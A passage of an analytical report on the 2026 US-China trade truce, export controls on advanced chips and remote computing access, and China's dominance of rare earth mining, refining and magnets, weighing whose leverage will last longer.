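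China responded more mildly when the US moved to close loopholes in its chip controls the same month. On 4 June a MOFCOM spokesperson criticised the move and urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices", but announced no countermeasure, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

### The truce in late 2026

The Busan suspensions were due to expire on 10 November 2026. Czin had predicted that this date would help China because it fell close to the midterm elections and Trump would hate for the deal to collapse just before the vote. The two sides agreed on an extension in September, during Xi's visit to Washington, and the deadline passed without a crisis. They also proposed 60 billion dollars' worth of reciprocal tariff cuts but have not finalised them.

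On 9 November MOFCOM extended its suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date. MOFCOM also extended its suspension of the export ban on 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

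Global Rift calls the short extension a reminder of "who holds the switch", but both governments can restore the measures they suspended. If China lets its suspension lapse in January, Washington can let the Affiliates Rule come back, and neither has to write new rules. They could easily return to the situation of autumn 2025, but each side also knows exactly what would follow.

Neither government was satisfied with the deal it was extending. In a call on 6 November, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, urged Chinese vice premier He Lifeng to carry out China's commitments, especially on rare earths and farm goods, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). The vice premier expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions. Rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated.

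### The chip rule of November 2026

Nine days after that call, Washington issued a new chip control. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted AI chips by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The rule is meant to prevent this by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

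The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Commerce Department to issue it. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also leads the talks with China, so Chinese officials could hardly blame this rule on a junior agency acting without the negotiators' knowledge.

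The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It is the closest parallel so far to September 2025, when Washington also tightened export controls during negotiations. China's first reaction was similar too. The foreign ministry promised "necessary measures", the phrase MOFCOM had used about the Affiliates Rule. MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). MOFCOM also complained that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, the use of the May agreement that Czin had warned about.

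In 2025 the measures came ten days later. This time China does not appear to have announced any by early December. On 24 November, five days after the rule took effect, MOFCOM instead prolonged a concession by keeping its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States suspended for two more months, to 27 January, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026).

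China may be holding back its response until the meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December, or until the January deadline, when it could bring back the October controls by doing nothing. Or it may think the remote-access rule matters less than the Affiliates Rule, which would have hit thousands of companies. It may also value the truce enough to put up with some new restrictions. Shen said the Chinese see such American moves as a natural part of the relationship.

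Whatever the reason, the rule counts against the claim that pushing back pays. By Chan's account, China's main goal was to stop American measures from expanding, but Washington closed chip loopholes in June 2026, blacklisted 80 companies and then restricted remote access. China's rare earth controls have kept one American rule suspended for more than a year but have not stopped Washington from writing others.

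## What trade and production figures show about mutual dependence

How long China can use rare earths as leverage depends on how badly other countries need its supply and how soon they could replace it. The same two factors determine how long the United States can use its control over advanced chips as leverage.

### China's share, from mine to magnet

Estimates of China's share come mainly from the US Geological Survey, which tracks mining, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which also covers refining and magnets. Most of the figures below come from Sanderson (2026), *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*. Another, for the elements used in magnets, comes from the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

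| Stage | China's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths | 69 percent | US Geological Survey estimate for 2025: 270,000 of about 390,000 tonnes |
| Mining, magnet rare earths only | 60 percent | IEA estimate for 2024 |
| Separation and refining | 91 percent | IEA estimate for 2024 |
| Strong (sintered) magnets | 94 percent | IEA estimate; about 50 percent in 2005 |

The Survey's mining estimate of 270,000 tonnes is rougher than it looks. China did not publish its production quotas for 2025, and the estimate equals the 2024 quota, so the Survey may have assumed that nothing changed.

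Refining is the one stage where China's dominance of rare earths may have begun to weaken. Refining became more concentrated for most critical minerals in 2025, but the IEA names rare earths as the notable exception. The new refining capacity outside China is still small, according to *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

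China itself depends on imports for heavy rare earths. Its own clay deposits are depleted, and Myanmar's are now the world's largest source. In late 2024 a rebel group, the Kachin Independence Army, seized important mines near the Chinese border and put a 20 percent levy on exports. In March 2025 Myanmar's exports were little more than 300 tonnes, down 89 percent from a year earlier. China's rare earth imports from all countries fell 24 percent in 2025, to 101,062 tonnes, which was still more than it exported.

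The drop in March came just before China's first rare earth controls. Sanderson suggests that China may have wanted to keep scarce heavy rare earths for its own factories. That would give China a reason to keep requiring licences whatever Washington does, though it could also have been retaliating for Trump's tariffs.

### The fall and recovery of exports

Chinese customs data record the tonnage and destination of each product exported. Magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, recovered once MOFCOM began issuing licences, and ended the year above their 2024 level. Exports of rare earths in all forms rose 12.9 percent, to a record 62,585 tonnes.

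Most of the restriction in supply doesn't show up in these totals, because much of what China exports is lanthanum and cerium, which it has in surplus. Lanthanum oxide sold for about a dollar a kilogram in 2025, compared with 73 dollars for neodymium oxide. Exports of dysprosium oxide, which foreign magnet makers need, fell to zero in May. In Sanderson's reading, China withheld ingredients from rival magnet makers and sold the world more finished magnets.

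American buyers did worse than Europeans. In November 2025, magnet shipments to Europe were 60 percent higher than a year earlier, while US imports were 11 percent lower, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. CSIS concludes that US imports never returned to their 2024 level, but Sanderson reports that magnet exports to the United States were back to their 2024 average by July. Shipments varied a great deal, so one good month could explain the difference.

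China's yttrium exports to the United States fell from 333 tons in the eight months before the export controls to 17 tons in the eight months after. Aerospace companies, which coat engine parts with yttrium to keep them from melting, had to ration their supplies.

The shortage continued into 2026. Teer, a policy analyst at the EU Institute for Security Studies, writes that China kept exports of most controlled materials well below normal in the first half of the year.

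Annual totals also hide the timing of the disruption. Britain imported 8 percent more magnets from China in 2025 than in 2024, but its magnet imports in June were only 59 tonnes, down from more than 100 a year before. A factory that holds few spare parts can't wait for imports to recover later in the year. Carmakers and other manufacturers in the United States, Europe and Asia ran short, some cut production, and several temporarily stopped production lines. Trade associations and companies are the main sources for these stoppages, so it is clear that they happened but not how much output was lost.

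### When supply from elsewhere might be enough

The Mountain Pass mine produced 8,900 tons of rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, the most in decades. That covered a third of American consumption, according to CSIS. Imports covered the rest, and 71 percent of them came from China, so China supplied just under half of what American industry used.

Other countries depend on China more than these figures show, because the figures leave out rare earths inside imported goods. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* found that other countries generally buy more minerals from China inside magnets, wafers and batteries than they buy directly.

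CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in American government commitments to new supply. The Department of Defense became the largest shareholder in MP Materials and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. The US export credit agency has issued letters of intent worth nearly $4 billion, but these are not yet loans.

Companies have announced, planned or begun building magnet factories in the United States that could have up to 50,000 tonnes of annual capacity ready by 2030, according to John Ormerod, an American magnet expert whom Sanderson cites. The country imports only about 3,000 tonnes of magnets a year. Much of that capacity may never open, and the plants that do will need the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium. Lynas produced the first commercial dysprosium oxide outside China only in May 2025, at its plant in Malaysia, and MP Materials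 planned to start separating heavy rare earths in mid-2026.

Forecasts of when all this will be enough range from the end of the decade to well beyond it:

- CSIS expects new projects to meet a considerable part of US defence needs by the end of the decade, but doubts whether they can supply commercial industry, especially with heavy rare earths.
- Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, thinks new projects could significantly weaken China's position by the early 2030s if they reach their planned capacity.
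- Teer (2026), in *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon*, writes that American, Japanese and European efforts are not on track to replace China's output within ten years, in either volume or range.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Weapons makers need far less material than carmakers, Camba assumes the plans succeed, and Teer counts all the critical materials that China dominates. But even the modest goal of supplying weapons makers is behind schedule. From 1 January 2027 the Department of Defense will bar its suppliers from using Chinese rare earths and magnets, and CSIS doubted that suppliers could comply in time.

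### How the chip controls slow China and spur it on

Chan (2026) described China's dependence on American chips in his testimony to Congress on 16 April. Chinese-made chips had about 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei accounted for roughly half of those sales. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the market.

The 41 percent figure, from the market research firm IDC, is a share of the Chinese market and is a poor measure of computing power. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's best. The figure also partly reflects the American controls, because Chinese companies could not legally buy those Nvidia chips.

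Chan identified manufacturing as China's main near-term bottleneck. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. They use older machines and print a layer in several passes, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of each working chip. They still aim to increase advanced chip production fivefold within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though Chan thought practical use was probably years away.

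Chan argues that American chip controls slow China's AI development now, because Chinese labs struggle to get enough computing power, but may speed up its chip development over the medium and long term. Labs that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia now work with Huawei and Cambricon to make their software run well on Chinese hardware. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is testing a Chinese lithography machine. These companies gain customers and feedback from one another that they might not have had if American products were freely available. Chan still told Congress to keep the controls, but to use them selectively and put most of its effort into America's own AI industry.

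Some of this would have happened anyway. In *China's technology long game*, a newsletter essay on the country's Five-Year Plans, Chan finds that the government was targeting semiconductors as early as 1978. At the time, it saw foreign technology as a chance to catch up. That changed after the first Trump administration nearly crippled Huawei and ZTE in 2018 and 2019. The plan for 2021 to 2025 treated foreign technology as a source of "chokepoints" that China had to escape. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, continues that effort and gives AI a central place, especially in robots and other machines.

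In the essay, Chan relies on the wording of the plans, including how often certain phrases appear. This is good evidence of what the government wanted, but not of what it achieved. It suggests that American pressure gave an old project more urgency and a new purpose, and Chan told Congress much the same.

The essay mentions rare earths only in passing, as a target in the early 1980s and again in the 2010s. Sanderson quotes the new plan's instruction to "continuously enhance competitive advantages" in rare earths. China's government is trying to escape American control over chips while strengthening its own control over minerals.

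### Do mineral controls also create competitors?

If being cut off makes a country build its own supply, China's mineral controls should eventually weaken China. This is an inference from Chan's reasoning about chips, since his testimony does not mention rare earths. It fits the point in "Double-edged swords" that coercive tools also hurt the country using them.

CSIS thinks China's controls have already backfired, because they led other countries to cooperate on supply chains that avoid China. Investors also have a reason to fund these supply chains, since dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China in the spring of 2026, according to the IEA. But global investment in critical minerals as a whole fell 9 percent in 2025, the year China used its controls most aggressively.

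Japan has been trying the longest to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. After China cut off its supply in 2010, the Japanese government financed Lynas as an alternative to Chinese suppliers. Sanderson considers Japan the most successful country outside China at finding other sources, but China still provided about 76 percent of Japan's rare earth imports in January 2026. According to Rhodium Group, Japan's effort also seems to have sped up its magnet makers' move to countries where they could use Chinese materials.

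China can also weaken the incentive to compete with it. When it raised its production quotas in 2023 and 2024, prices fell and foreign projects looked less profitable. Chinese magnet makers get a 13 percent tax refund on exports that is unavailable to foreign makers buying the same Chinese materials. Teer argues that China let exports recover in late 2025 because a complete halt would have set off an all-out search for alternatives, but kept them low enough to prevent stockpiling.

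The United States does something similar with chips. It has allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is two generations behind its best products. Camba thinks such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware and delay a full break.

### Which hold will last longer

China refines 91 percent of the world's rare earths, and American and allied firms make roughly 90 percent of chipmaking equipment, according to Camba. Although these market shares are almost equal, a cut-off of rare earths would affect buyers very differently from a cut-off of chipmaking equipment.

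A magnet factory uses up dysprosium every day and stops when its stocks run out. Stocks vary widely between companies. Hyundai and Kia held about a year's supply, while companies that order parts just in time had almost none. A chip factory can keep using the machines it already has, so an equipment ban hurts it more slowly, as it falls behind competitors with newer machines.

The lack of good substitutes for rare earths matters more than their price. Tripling the price would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car, according to the IEA's *Policy pathways* (2026). Carmakers would readily pay that, but they can't finish a car without the magnets, and motors that don't use rare earths perform less well. A small trade can therefore threaten a very large amount of production. Enlit World reports an IEA estimate that China's October 2025 controls could put 6.5 trillion dollars of annual production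 outside China at risk if China fully enforced them. That figure is the value of the exposed goods, not a forecast of losses.

The United States can replace the supply it depends on faster than China can. Camba points out that Western companies developed the main methods for separating rare earths decades ago, so other countries mostly need money, permits and practice. China still has to master extreme ultraviolet lithography. Camba accepts that heavy rare earths will take longer to replace than light ones.

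How much rare earth restrictions cost China is more disputed. Camba argues that a ban raises prices inside China and hurts Chinese manufacturers, citing a 40 percent jump in the price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in August 2025. This is a poor example because the April controls did not cover those two elements, and Sanderson attributes their rising price to tight supply and demand from electric cars, wind turbines and robots. For the heavy rare earths that China restricted, the fivefold price gap suggests that foreign buyers bore most of the cost. Gerard DiPippo, an economist at Eurasia Group, accordingly treats rare earths as a weapon that costs China uniquely little in the Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching*.

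David Kemp takes the opposite view in C3 Solutions' *Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat*, published in October 2026. He argues that China's dominance is mostly a by-product of specialisation, domestic industrial policy and the West's retreat from a polluting industry. Using that dominance as a weapon sacrifices the economic benefits the industry exists to provide, which probably limits how far China will go. Kemp and DiPippo can both be right, depending on what China withholds. China loses few sales by holding back a few tonnes of dysprosium oxide but would lose many by stopping magnet exports. In 2025 it chose to restrict the oxide and sell more magnets.

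Kemp also writes that China's controls have come overwhelmingly in response to restrictions by the United States and its allies. That describes 2023 to 2025 fairly well, but in 2026 China restricted trade with Japan in response to a statement about security. In January it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had suggested that Japan might help defend Taiwan. A month later it put TDK, one of the largest magnet makers outside China, on a watch list.

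Camba concludes that the American hold on chips will last longer than China's on rare earths, because rare earth pressure works best at the start and then encourages investment in other sources, while each new generation of chips puts the most advanced ones out of China's reach again. He adds that Chinese purchases of American chips help fund the next generation. Chan's figures, published three months later, weaken that last point, since a growing share of Chinese chip spending goes to Huawei and Cambricon. Chan's account of the manufacturing bottleneck supports the rest of Camba's argument.

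Teer gives reasons to doubt the other half of the forecast, that China's hold will soon fade. He argues that industry cannot end the dependence alone, and he calls government support for new mines and plants "essential but insufficient" because rare earths are one of many Chinese chokepoints, along with batteries, specialised chemicals and older types of chips. New producers need customers who will not go back to cheaper Chinese goods, so Teer wants the United States and Europe to align their tariffs and public purchasing rules. Rhodium Group agrees that demand is the problem but warns that guaranteed high mineral prices could make allied manufacturers less competitive and shift the dependence from metals to finished products.

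Camba is probably right about the most advanced chips, and about light rare earths and magnets for weapons, where new supply is closest. China could keep its hold on heavy rare earths for ordinary industry well into the 2030s. By then, Chinese chips may be good enough for much of the country's everyday AI work, even if they still trail Nvidia's. In the next two or three years, neither country can replace what it needs from the other.
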